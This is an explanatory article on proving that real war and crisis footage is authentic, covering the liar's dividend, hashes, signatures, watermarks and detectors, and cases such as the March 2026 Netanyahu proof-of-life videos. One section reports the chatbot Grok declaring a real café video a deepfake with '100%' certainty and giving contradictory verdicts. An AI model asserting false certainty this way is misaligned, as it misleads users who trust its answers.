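# Proving that real footage is real in wars and crises

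## What has to be proved when real footage is called fake

Authenticating a recording means showing that a photograph, video or audio clip is what it appears to be. Courts and newsrooms did this long before AI, mostly to catch forgeries. Generative AI, software that produces realistic pictures, speech and video on request, has made it common to have to defend genuine recordings too. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can call a real video fake, and someone then has to show that it is real. In a war, people may have only minutes to decide whether to believe footage that could help show whether a leader is alive or who bombed a school.

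Authentic footage is a recording that a camera or microphone made of something that took place in front of it, and that nobody has materially altered since. Synthetic footage is images, video or sound that AI generated or materially altered. Ordinary editing, such as brightening a clip, is not a material alteration, but using AI to add a person who was not there is. By these definitions, a staged scene filmed by a real camera is authentic footage, and so is an old clip from one war posted as news from another. Both can deceive, but the falsehood is in what people say about the recording.

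### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. The term comes from the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. *Deepfakes* (2018), a short essay they published that February, discussed what AI forgeries of real people might do to democracy, privacy and national security. By July they had drafted a full-length article on the subject, *Deep Fakes* (2018), which the *California Law Review* published in 2019.

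*Deep Fakes* is mostly about forgeries that people believe, such as an invented clip of a candidate on the eve of an election, but its passage on the liar's dividend is about denials. Chesney and Citron argued that someone incriminated by a genuine recording can forge a second one that contradicts it, though an expert may expose the forgery. The person can also simply declare the genuine recording a deepfake. This takes no skill, and it becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes, so the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". Warnings can therefore backfire, because people who learn only that video is easy to fake have a reason to doubt every video, including real ones.

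In 2018, Chesney and Citron predicted that partisanship would make the problem worse. People tend to accept evidence that suits them and discount the rest, and deepfakes give them a respectable excuse to ignore recordings they dislike. Cases have since accumulated, and researchers have tried to measure in experiments how much people benefit from falsely calling real footage fake.

### Six questions in one

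Two people who argue over whether a video is real may be arguing about different things. "Is it real?" covers at least six questions:

1. Is the file unaltered since it left the camera, or the software, that produced it?
2. Who made it?
3. When?
4. Where?
5. Did the scene happen in front of a camera, or did software generate it?
6. Is the description honest? Do the caption and commentary give a fair account of what the recording shows?

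A dispute can be about any one of them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 168. Some people then claimed that a video of the attack came from Peshawar, Pakistan, but the German broadcaster DW found it genuine. That dispute was about where and when the video was filmed, not whether AI had made it. Investigators have long had to establish place and date. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) reports that those who preserve evidence for possible trials must now also show whether an image is synthetic. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the institute that the flood of fakes slows the work down.

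A clip from Gaza shows how a recording can hold up on the other questions while people still dispute whether it is described honestly. In the clip, which began to spread on 27 May 2025, a person in a camouflage face covering and a baseball cap makes a heart sign in front of a crowd of Palestinians, who cheer as they wait for food behind rows of fencing. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an aid organisation backed by the United States and Israel that worked outside the United Nations, ran the site. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet that got the clip from the foundation, reports that it lasts 17 seconds and that some posts calling it AI-generated drew millions of views.

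NBC News investigated the clip, and NBC Miami (2025) published the results. To confirm the location, reporters matched the light poles and fence lines in the clip with satellite pictures and with drone video from the Israeli military. Israel had only recently built the site, so the clip could not be an old recording. As for who made it, the foundation's spokesperson confirmed that its team had distributed the clip but could not identify the person in it. A reverse image search matched the person's gloves to a kind that American contractors had worn in Gaza. To check whether the scene was real, NBC consulted Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of GetReal Security, a company that looks for AI fakes. Farid saw no obvious sign of AI. Objects kept their features as the camera panned back and forth, the shadows were consistent with one another, and the sound of the wind matched the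 picture.

Evidence like Farid's becomes less convincing as generators improve, because it relies on what they do badly at the time. The match with the satellite pictures holds up better. Together they were strong evidence that a camera had recorded a real crowd at that site.

They did not address what many doubters objected to. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, call the clip propaganda, meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation at a time when human rights organisations were reporting starvation as a weapon of war. "The footage was real; the framing was the lie," they write. ARIJ's *Manipulated Images and Denial of Starvation in Gaza* similarly argues that the foundation's images in general are "not necessarily fake", but that the foundation directed them and left out the famine around them. The foundation called any claim that its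 documentation was fake "false and irresponsible", and it had a point about the authenticity of this clip. But hungry people who cheer when food arrives look the same whether or not they approve of whoever is handing it out, so no forensic test could settle what the clip meant.

The Minab backpack picture posed the reverse problem, since the strike and the deaths were real but the picture almost certainly recorded neither. On the day of the strike, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to the school, as Tuquero (2026) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In *What's real anymore?*, an account by the news agency AFP, Chopra (2026) reports that the agency found the picture very likely AI-generated. One Reddit user wrote, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real". That is a fair remark about the war, but it doesn't make the picture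 evidence of the strike.

The fake backpack picture was also unnecessary, since Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim* (2026) describes authentic video of workers digging through the rubble of the school with a dust-covered backpack in view. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology threats at the human rights organisation WITNESS, told PolitiFact that the exposure of such fakes "now provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred". Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, examined another widely shared picture of the Minab strike, and the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu judged that it was also AI-generated.

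### Disbelief and denial

Genuine footage is rejected in two ways. In the first, public disbelief, an official releases an authentic recording and people refuse to accept it. In March 2026, for example, crowds online took real videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for AI. Iran's foreign minister met the same reaction when he posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves a few days after the Minab strike. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot note the irony that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

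The other is official denial, in which a person in power rejects an inconvenient recording. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, reports that when a Fox News interviewer asked Donald Trump about the Minab investigation on 14 July 2026, he suggested that photographs of American munitions at the school "are AI". Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026) contrasts this with the work of the research group Forensic Architecture, which identified the profile of a Tomahawk in footage of a second wave of strikes. The United States is the only party to the war that has that missile. In March Trump had also called images of a huge Tehran rally "totally AI-generated", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*.

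Official denials are sometimes correct, which is partly why false ones are useful. In the same month as the remark about the rally, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire was fake, and they were right.

The difference between public disbelief and official denial matters for any method of proof. An official whose footage is doubted wants to prove it real and usually can, with the original file, the camera and often a new appearance by the person shown. An official who denies a recording has no wish to help, so the burden of proof falls on bystanders, bereaved families and reporters, who may have only a compressed copy of a clip whose maker is afraid to come forward. Chesney and Citron mainly had denial in mind. Public disbelief may involve no liar, since many doubters are sincere, though an official's opponents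 can still benefit from the doubt.

### Why the accusation is cheap and the proof costly

A person who calls a video fake does not have to say which of the six questions it fails. Alimardani described the accusation to PolitiFact as "low-effort, high-impact", and told the Reuters Institute that accounts rejected genuine Minab images because "the lighting is too good". One commenter on the aid-site clip called it AI-generated, then added that nothing could be believed because it "could just as easily have been AI generated". NBC needed satellite imagery, drone video, a spokesperson, a reverse image search and a forensic expert to answer comments like that one.

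People who wrongly call real footage fake also face few consequences. In September 2024 Trump said that a photograph of him with the writer E. Jean Carroll "could've been AI-generated, I don't know". PetaPixel's *Trump Claims Photo of Him and E. Jean Carroll* (2024) points out that New York magazine had published the picture in 2019, years before image generators could produce anything like it. A year later, according to Fortune (2025), Trump blamed AI for a video of a White House window, and the main consequence was a joke on late-night television.

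Proving authenticity can be exhausting for people without an organization behind them. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, had a blanket with garbled English lettering, which is common on cheap textiles. Strangers took the lettering for an AI error and concluded that he did not exist. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* found that the accusations continued however much proof he posted. Accusers can also fabricate evidence. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and the doctored copy then circulated as evidence that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. It kept circulating even after an investigator found the original.

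Alimardani and Rigot explain why false claims that real footage is fake succeed even when they are disproved. The claim only has to create "an interval of doubt", because people have already doubted the footage by the time the correction arrives. Fact-checkers are also short-staffed. By 1 April 2026, AFP alone had published more than 500 debunks about the Middle East war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI.

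### Hashes, signatures, watermarks and detectors

Most technical answers to the accusation use one or more of four tools, and each bears on only some of the six questions.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and the formula's design makes it impractical to build a second file with the same string. Two people can compare hashes to tell whether they hold identical files. A mismatch does not show bad faith, because social media platforms also change a video's hash when they compress it.

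A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer has two matching keys, which are very long numbers, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. Software combines the file's hash with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. If it does, whoever controlled the secret key signed exactly this file. The check doesn't show whether the caption is true. C2PA, the main open standard for recording where a file came from, relies on such signatures.

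A watermark is a signal that software hides in a picture or sound so that a matching detector can find it later. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* describes one case. Iranian players really had held up school bags in memory of the Minab children, but a picture that went viral during the World Cup carried SynthID, a watermark that Google developed, which showed that OpenAI's tools had generated it. Finding such a mark is good evidence that AI made or edited a picture, but finding none does little to prove that a photograph is real, because many generators add no mark.

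A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether footage is AI-generated. Developers typically train it on many authentic and synthetic examples, and it returns a score. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Shows Iranian World Cup Player Displaying Symbolic School Backpack*, ran what appears to be the same football picture through a detector, which correctly rated it 99.8 percent "likely to be AI-generated". Another tool gave one of the genuine Netanyahu videos 96.9 percent. That was a false positive, a verdict of "AI-generated" on authentic footage, and a reader could not have recognized the mistake from the score alone.

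### Four approaches and three tests

People can try to prove that footage is authentic in four broad ways. They can sign it at the camera, which creates a checkable record from the moment of capture. They can have the person whose existence or presence is in doubt appear live and do something nobody could have prepared in advance. They can bring in independent witnesses, such as news agencies and fact-checkers, who vouch for the footage because they were there or have examined the evidence. Or they can run detection tools.

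Proof that footage is real has to come in time. Wars have many of what Chesney and Citron called "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make choices they cannot take back. The proof also has to change minds, and Chesney and Citron doubted that detection software would persuade people with strong opposing biases. Finally, it has to work for footage that nobody could sign. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that in the spring of 2026 most phones did not sign images at capture. If audiences come to expect a signature, a witness's true recording from an ordinary phone could become easier to dismiss.

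## The Netanyahu videos of March 2026

Rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu had died spread in March 2026, during the second week of the war with Iran. He was as well placed as any official to prove his footage real, and between 15 and 17 March he released three videos to show that he was alive. People searched each new video for signs of AI, and some still insisted that he was dead even after foreign reporters had questioned him in person.

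### A prime minister few people could see

In the first two weeks of the war, Israelis saw Netanyahu mostly in videos distributed by his own office. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, reported for Reuters that he had visited at least two missile-damaged towns, a hospital, a port and military bases, with little or no media access. Emergency rules banned public gatherings, so there were also fewer passers-by to film him on their phones. When flight-tracking sites showed the state aircraft going to Berlin at the start of the war, some people decided that he had fled. They claimed that a video of him on the roof of the military headquarters in Tel Aviv was faked with a green screen, according to All Israel News' *The AI wars* (2026).

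People who suspected Netanyahu's office of using AI also had a precedent. In the first days of the war, his official account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to urge Iranians to take to the streets, speaking Farsi, a language he does not speak. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a digest of checks by European public broadcasters, reports that the Spanish team VerificaRTVE found the picture real and the sound AI-generated. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the Canadian research group had found AI-generated videos the previous autumn in an Israeli-backed campaign that encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government.

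The death rumours took off on 9 March, with claims that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother Iddo. People shared film of a burning house as evidence. Full Fact, in *Footage of US fire falsely claimed to show Netanyahu home*, matched it to a fire in Galloway, New Jersey, that a local photographer had posted a month earlier. One copy on X had more than three million views. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) follows the story day by day for PolitiFact. A related rumour of a strike on Netanyahu's own home seems to have come from Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which cited remarks by Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, on the Russian-backed channel RT.

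After that, people took almost any event as a clue that Netanyahu was dead. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel. Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting on 11 March, and a post asking why drew 486,800 views. On 12 March the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, left a Sky News interview because the president wanted him, and returned an hour and three-quarters later. A post that paired the clip with the words "Netanyahu is dead" reached 8.3 million views, though Bessent said on his return that the president was in great spirits.

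Fakes circulated alongside the real clips. One video, apparently AI-generated, showed a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble while two rescue workers melted into each other. On 13 March an X account calling itself "The Kremlin" posted what looked like a screenshot of a statement from the prime minister's office. The statement, of which there is no other trace, said officials were still trying "to establish contact" with him.

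Rolli IQ, a social media monitoring tool, counted 218,580 appearances of "Netanyahu is dead" on X, Bluesky, Reddit, YouTube, Threads and Facebook between 9 and 17 March. The count measures how much people talked about the rumour, and may well include posts that mocked or debunked it.

### Six fingers

Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war on Thursday 12 March, when he had no particular reason to prove that he was alive. According to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’*, he spoke by video link from an undisclosed location and took questions from Israeli journalists. The exchange was fairly good evidence that he was alive, but most people who argued about the event were looking at a single frame of it.

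In the frame, Netanyahu's right hand seems to have an extra finger. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (2026) traces the frame to an X post from the same day, which asked whether Netanyahu was "no more". According to Chopra, the post got nearly five million views. The frame was a screenshot of a rebroadcast, and the logos and captions of several news channels covered most of the original mark of Israel's Government Press Office.

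The press office had posted the full video on YouTube, where anyone could check it. At about 34 seconds, a shadow on Netanyahu's palm briefly looks like an extra finger. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, found five fingers on each hand and no irregularities in the rest of the footage, in which he gestures a great deal. Chopra adds that the most advanced generators had by then largely stopped producing extra fingers, so a good fake would probably not have contained the mistake the doubters were looking for.

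### The café

On Sunday 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from The Sataf, a café in the hills outside Jerusalem. An aide behind the camera tells him that people say he is dead. He replies that he is "dead" for coffee and for his people, a pun on Hebrew slang for being crazy about something. Then he holds up one hand after the other and invites viewers to count his fingers. The video was supposed to show that he was alive and in public that day, and to rebut the claim about a sixth finger.

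After the fingers, viewers turned to the coffee cup. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) collects their remarks. "He takes a huge sip of his coffee, and it stays 100% full," one commenter wrote. Another noticed that the leaf pattern in the foam was still intact after the sip. Others thought the coffee should have spilled, that his jacket pocket jumped, that stains came and went, or that the shelves behind him had the wrong perspective. One commenter objected that the cup would have been too hot to hold for so long, an objection that would also apply to many real cups of coffee.

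*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), an investigation for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, attributes the motionless coffee and the jumping pocket to heavy video compression, and the vanishing stains to a cut between two shots. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail and small changes between frames, which can include slight movement on the surface of a drink. This is a good general explanation, but it is weaker at explaining why this particular cup looked full, and nobody could prove how much Netanyahu had swallowed.

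The claim about the till was easier to test because it was specific. A post on X announced a "SMOKING GUN", claiming that the screen on the counter showed a date in 2024, which would have made the video old footage. Thompson (2026), in *Netanyahu Video Does NOT Display 2024 Date on Coffee Shop Register*, checked the highest-resolution copy and found the date "15/03/2026", the day of the post.

Several groups checked the rest of the video, and their methods covered different gaps.

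Lubell and Elwelly confirmed the place and date the same day. Reuters compared the room with file pictures of the café and confirmed the date from several photographs and videos of the visit that the café had posted that Sunday. The café wrote on Instagram that it was "very happy to host the Prime Minister and his office" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). The Online Citizen also mentions surveillance footage from the café. The café's images are probably the best single piece of evidence because they came from cameras other than Netanyahu's, but the café was delighted to have him as a guest, so it is not a disinterested witness.

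Tuquero, writing for PolitiFact, separately compared the footage with a video of the café's interior that a design studio had posted in September 2025. The beams and a pair of shelves matched. This shows that the setting was a real room, but a synthetic Netanyahu could still have been placed in it. Another clip circulating at the time appeared to show Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader, in the same café, and pro-Iranian accounts used it to argue that all recent footage of Netanyahu was AI-generated.

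PolitiFact put that question to forensic analysts. GetReal Security, the company Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign that AI had generated or manipulated the audio or the video. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his colleague Marco Postiglione also analysed the videos, with mixed results. Tuquero does not break those results down, so it is hard to know how much doubt they should leave. The two researchers did read the year on the till as 2026, as Thompson had.

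The most thorough examination of the café video came through WITNESS, whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes disputed clips to forensic specialists. BOOM submitted the video, and three independent teams tested it for face-swapping, lips that did not match the speech, inconsistent pixels and unnatural movement. Some of the tools flagged oddities around the cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and the jacket. They attributed the blurred background and smooth skin to a phone's portrait mode. The facial muscles and gaze moved as a real person's would. None of the three teams found significant evidence of manipulation, and the overall verdict was "very likely authentic". BOOM published it on 20 March, five days after Netanyahu posted the video.

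The case for forgery rested on a cup of coffee that looked too full. A forgery is not strictly impossible, but it would have required a convincing synthetic likeness of Netanyahu, the right date on the till and a café willing to publish false pictures of the visit.

Netanyahu's office answered its critics by releasing more video. Content Credentials, the signed records of a file's origin, played no visible part. The accounts of the checks by PolitiFact, AFP and BOOM do not mention finding any on the March videos, but they also do not describe a search for them, so an original file may have had some. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told BOOM that the work on C2PA would help with such disputes.

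### The street and the hallway

The second video, posted on 16 March, shows Netanyahu outdoors, chatting with people and posing for pictures, with more movement and more bystanders than in the café video. This time, skeptics pointed to a ring that seems to disappear from his finger and come back as he moves his arm. Chowdhury thinks the cause was almost certainly a drop in frame rate or blur from compression. By then, though, a Community Note under the video had made the objection look official by citing the ring and calling the footage fake. Community Notes are explanations that X lets volunteers attach to misleading posts.

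The bystanders had phones and had presumably kept their own pictures, which could in principle have settled the matter. The published fact-checks contain little about the bystanders, and most of the argument remained about the ring.

In the third video, from 17 March, Netanyahu walks down a hallway with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, who tells him that "the president asked me to come and make sure you were okay". Netanyahu confirms that he is alive and jokes that the two of them shake hands with five fingers each. The video added the word of a known public figure who could be asked about it afterwards.

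Some viewers zoomed in on Netanyahu's ears and decided that their size and shape did not match older photographs. Candace Owens, an American commentator with a large following, pointed to his use of "ain't", which she thought he would not say. While she was wondering on air why he did not prove he was alive the way he used to, her producer interrupted to tell her that a statement by Netanyahu was streaming live.

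Huckabee himself wrote on X that it was "very much a real meeting", that he had been there, and that there was no AI in it, and he added another photograph. His account is better evidence than any measurement of the ears, provided one trusts him. But his government was fighting the war alongside Netanyahu's, and anyone who thought Israel was hiding its leader's death would hardly expect the American ambassador to reveal it.

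### Wrong verdicts from machines

Huckabee's post was a reply to Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had described the hallway video as "satirical AI-generated content". The Logical Indian notes that Grok also called the same footage authentic when other people asked. Throughout the week, users who wanted a neutral opinion asked Grok, and people used screenshots of its answers as evidence in the dispute.

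The doubts had started with the fingers in the still. On 13 March, Grok told a user that the right hand "clearly shows six fingers" and that it could find no matching original from the French channel BFM TV. The original came from the Israeli press office. Grok had apparently mistaken the channel whose logo appeared on a third-hand screenshot for the source.

NDTV reproduces Grok's answers about the café clip, which were even firmer. Grok called the clip "a deepfake" and, when a user pressed the point, said it was "100% sure". Its reasons had little to do with the image. It said that a prime minister discussing military operations in a public café was implausible, that it knew of no report of such an event, and that "the original post" described the clip as unreleased AI technology. Netanyahu's own caption, in Hebrew, was roughly "They say I'm what? Watch", so the description must have come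 from someone else's post. Grok had treated a doubter's label as evidence that the clip was fake. It later acknowledged that Netanyahu had visited a real café, and said that its earlier replies were based on the characteristics of the viral clip.

Grok's verdict on the café video rested mostly on context, but a detector got the video wrong too, producing the 96.9 percent false positive. People who already believed in the cover-up shared that score as proof that the video was fake, although Chopra reports that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. The section on the case for detection discusses why such tools misjudge compressed clips.

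One wrong verdict on real footage is still listed in an online monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. AI writes some of the monitor's text. *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* lists several videos, including the café one, as suspected deepfakes, based on visual anomalies that "Content creator Ryan Matta and other experts" had pointed out. The entry classes the affair as an "AI Hazard" because the video could plausibly mislead people. A label marks the text as AI-generated, and a disclaimer asks readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the OECD's official view.

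### After the press conference of 19 March

On Thursday 19 March Netanyahu held his second press conference of the war, this time in a room in Jerusalem with the foreign press. He opened by saying that he was alive and that "you are all witnesses". It was the first appearance in the sequence that independent cameras recorded from start to finish. Rediff's *I want to say I am alive* (2026) includes a pool photograph that Ronen Zvulun of Reuters took there, and Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026) describes footage from CNN and other outlets that shows journalists talking with him.

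Doubters pointed to Netanyahu's sleeves. In one shot, his left hand rests on the podium with only the coat visible, and seconds later an inner garment shows at the wrist. IBTimes UK's *Is Netanyahu Alive?* (2026) reports that this became known as "Sleevegate". Four days after the conference, DW's *Viral claims about Netanyahu's alleged death* (2026) was still rebutting claims that he was dead.

Several accounts come close to saying that proof had no effect, but they are informed impressions of how people who post reacted. Someone who saw the café video and accepted that Netanyahu was alive had no reason to write a comment. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. According to the headline on the All Israel News article, "millions" continued to believe he was dead, but the article cites no survey. Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare,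 told BOOM that people who lost one argument simply moved to "the next so-called piece of evidence", which fits the sequence of claims about the finger, cup, ring, ears and sleeve very well.

No pollster appears to have asked the public about the death rumour. The available figures, Rolli IQ's count and the views of individual posts, measure attention, and Rolli IQ's count stops two days before the in-person conference. Part of that attention may have been manufactured. Cyabra, an Israeli company that tracks disinformation, reported repeated captions and synchronised bursts of posting, and attributed 145 million views in the war's first two weeks to networks of tens of thousands of pro-Iranian accounts. That total covers more than the death rumour, and it comes from a firm in one of the warring countries. If it is roughly right, the volume of posts is a poor guide to how many people were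 persuaded.

The nearest thing to a measure of belief is a betting price. *Polymarket’s 5-cent signal*, TodayOnChain's summary of an article by the financial news site CoinDesk, reports that a contract on "Netanyahu out by March 31" stayed at 4 to 5 cents on the prediction market Polymarket through the rumours. The contract would pay a dollar if he left office for any reason by that date, so the price implied a 4 to 5 percent chance that he would. Bettors evidently did not think he was dead, but they had not thought so before the café video either, so the price shows no effect of the proof. It would also have missed the most committed believers, because someone convinced that Israel could hide the death for months had no reason to buy a contract that would pay only if he was out by the end of March.

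The Iranian news agency Tasnim had an interest in casting doubt on the footage. It published an article headlined "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake" that listed supposed signs of AI in the café clip, according to the CoinDesk article, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. Iranian state media had also helped to start the rumour that the clip contradicted.

Netanyahu's office continued to use AI after the episode. In July 2026 he posted an AI-generated video of a political rival, Gadi Eisenkot, running towards a young man and then veering away to embrace the Arab Israeli politician Mansour Abbas. *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son* (Fox, 2026) reports that many people thought the young man resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who had been killed in Gaza. Anyone who doubts a later real video from the same account can cite this one as a reason.

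## Other disputes over officials' footage, 2019 to 2026

Seven years before Netanyahu's café video, the government of Gabon released a recording of its president to end rumours about his health, but the rumours got worse. The case has become the standard example of a real video that people mistook for a deepfake, though part of the usual story is doubtful. Similar disputes followed in Myanmar and Iran. In other cases officials themselves blamed AI, once for a video that the official's own staff had already explained.

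### Ali Bongo's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon in central Africa, had a stroke on 24 October 2018 while he was in Riyadh for an economic forum. His office attributed his illness to "severe fatigue" and complained of fake news. According to a timeline by Africanews (2019), an unnamed foreign source spoke of a stroke on 7 November, but Gabon's vice-president did not confirm it until 9 December. By then Bongo was convalescing in Morocco, and people at home had seen only a few official pictures and a silent video of him.

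Bongo's critics thought the ruling family had a reason to hide his true condition. His father had become president in 1967. If Bongo proved unfit for office, the constitution required the president of the Senate to take over and the country to vote within 60 days.

On 31 December the government released Bongo's customary New Year address, which he had recorded in Rabat. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) describes him sitting in front of a coral-pink backdrop while the film cuts between two frontal angles. He blinks about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, called the video a deepfake and argued that Bongo's eyes and upper face were "immobile" and out of step with his jaw. Other critics thought Bongo's speech sounded different.

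A stroke ten weeks earlier might also explain the president's stiff face and altered speech. Marc Ona Essangui, an environmental activist, made this point to Mother Jones. He believed that the man in the video was Bongo, but that the government was using it to hide how ill he was.

On 7 January 2019, a week after the broadcast, soldiers of the Republican Guard seized the national radio station and called for an uprising. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, in DW's translation. He accused the people around Bongo of displaying a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties. He did not call the video fake anywhere in the soldiers' statement, which Financial Afrik (2019) printed in full. His complaint makes sense only if the video was real, because he was treating it as evidence of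 Bongo's condition. Later accounts often link the coup attempt to the deepfake rumour, but the statement does not support the link.

Julie Owono, who runs the digital rights group Internet Without Borders and brought the case to Mother Jones, remembers it differently. In The Ballot's interview *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears*, she says the plotters claimed not to recognise the man on television as the president. They may have said so elsewhere. The deepfake theory probably added to the general distrust, but there is little evidence that it motivated the soldiers.

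The coup failed within hours. The government announced the first arrests at about nine in the morning, and by early afternoon the security forces had killed two of the soldiers and found Ondo Obiang hiding under a bed near the radio station.

Experts took much longer. In March 2019, ten weeks after the broadcast, Hany Farid, who later examined the Gaza aid-site clip, told Mother Jones that "something doesn't look right". Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that detected synthetic media, did not think the video was a deepfake, but neither would give a definite answer. That September, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The State of Deepfakes*, a report for Deeptrace, that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation. They gave the finding half a sentence, did not describe the analysis, and put the stroke in the wrong month. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of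 deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) brought the finding to a wider public in October. Owono still maintained that experts had not ruled out a deepfake.

The Bongo footage is best explained as an edited but authentic recording of a sick man. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, a later summary of the case, attributes how he looked to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. The published forensic evidence for this explanation is weaker than the case's fame suggests, and Bongo's later appearances are much of the reason to believe it.

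Bongo made those appearances gradually, starting with short visits home from mid-January. An official video of the first visit showed him in a wheelchair with his eyes fixed. In early July a trade union coalition was still claiming, without evidence, that he was dead, and the authorities arrested four of its officials. On 16 August he attended a ceremony in the capital, Libreville, walking with difficulty and leaning on a cane. Arab News' *Gabon’s Bongo in first live public appearance after stroke* (2019) calls it his first live public appearance in nearly ten months, and international press cameras recorded it.

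After that, people argued mostly about how ill Bongo was, and the government gave them little reason to trust it on that question either. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* reports that the authorities censored almost all the online news sites that had criticised the secrecy. The authorities also withdrew a French radio correspondent's accreditation over a report on Bongo's condition at the next day's parade, and threatened Bloomberg with legal action for revealing that he was in a British hospital.

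### A confession in Myanmar

Like Bongo's government, which was hiding his illness, Myanmar's army came under suspicion over a video. The man in it, Phyo Min Thein, was the army's prisoner and had been chief minister of the Yangon region until the army seized power on 1 February 2021. In the video, which military-run television broadcast that March, he said he had bribed Aung San Suu Kyi, the elected leader the army had deposed. He described taking silk, dollars and gold bars to her house in "appropriate shopping bags".

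Many viewers immediately decided that the Myanmar minister's videotaped confession was a deepfake. Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* quotes one who thought the voice was not his and the movements repeated. According to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?*, the historian Thant Myint-U, who had met the minister dozens of times, agreed that the voice did not sound like his at all. A journalist who had interviewed the minister thought the same.

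Viewers then ran the video through free online detectors. One of them, Deepware, gave a 90 percent chance that it was a deepfake according to KrASIA, or 98 percent according to Tech Monitor. A rival tool from Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) found no deepfake. Viewers shared the high scores widely, which made their suspicion seem better founded than it was. WITNESS (2021) explained that the amateurs who ran these tests did not know how the tools worked or when they failed, and had no expert to ask.

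Sam Gregory of WITNESS gave a better answer within a day. He thought the video was more likely a forced confession that Phyo Min Thein had read from a teleprompter. Heavy compression could explain the odd lips, and fear and a bare room could explain some of the change in his voice. But Gregory said the picture quality was too low for a firm verdict, and the army might have lowered it deliberately to hide digital fakery. The sound also needed more analysis, and forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted could not be sure either.

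Stronger evidence came about six months later, when Phyo Min Thein appeared in court. Myanmar Now, a Burmese news outlet, reported that he testified as a main witness against Suu Kyi, and The Irrawaddy reported that her lawyers cross-examined him on 8 October 2021. The trial was closed to the public, so the account of his testimony came from her lawyers. That makes it more credible, since they would have had every reason to say so if he had denied the March confession.

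His testimony does not prove that he paid any bribes. Suu Kyi called his claims "absurd", and the justice minister of the underground government opposing the army suggested he may have acted under duress. In April 2022 the court sentenced Suu Kyi to five years in prison for corruption, as DW reported.

MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, a later commentary, states flatly that the video was a forced confession and that the detectors were wrong. This is very probably right, though no one seems to have published a conclusive test of the file. The doubters were wrong about the technology but had good reason to distrust the army. Of the six questions, the recording passes the one about whether the scene took place in front of a camera. It probably fails the one about honest description, because the army presented coerced words as a free confession.

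Gregory warned that if people called everything fake, the army would use the same argument against citizens' videos of its abuses.

### The graves at Minab

Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the Minab graves. It did not show a leader who had been absent from public view or anyone reading from a script, but opposition accounts abroad still called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later verification confirmed the photograph was real, but they do not say who checked it, how, or how long it took. The case is therefore little help in judging how quickly such proof can arrive.

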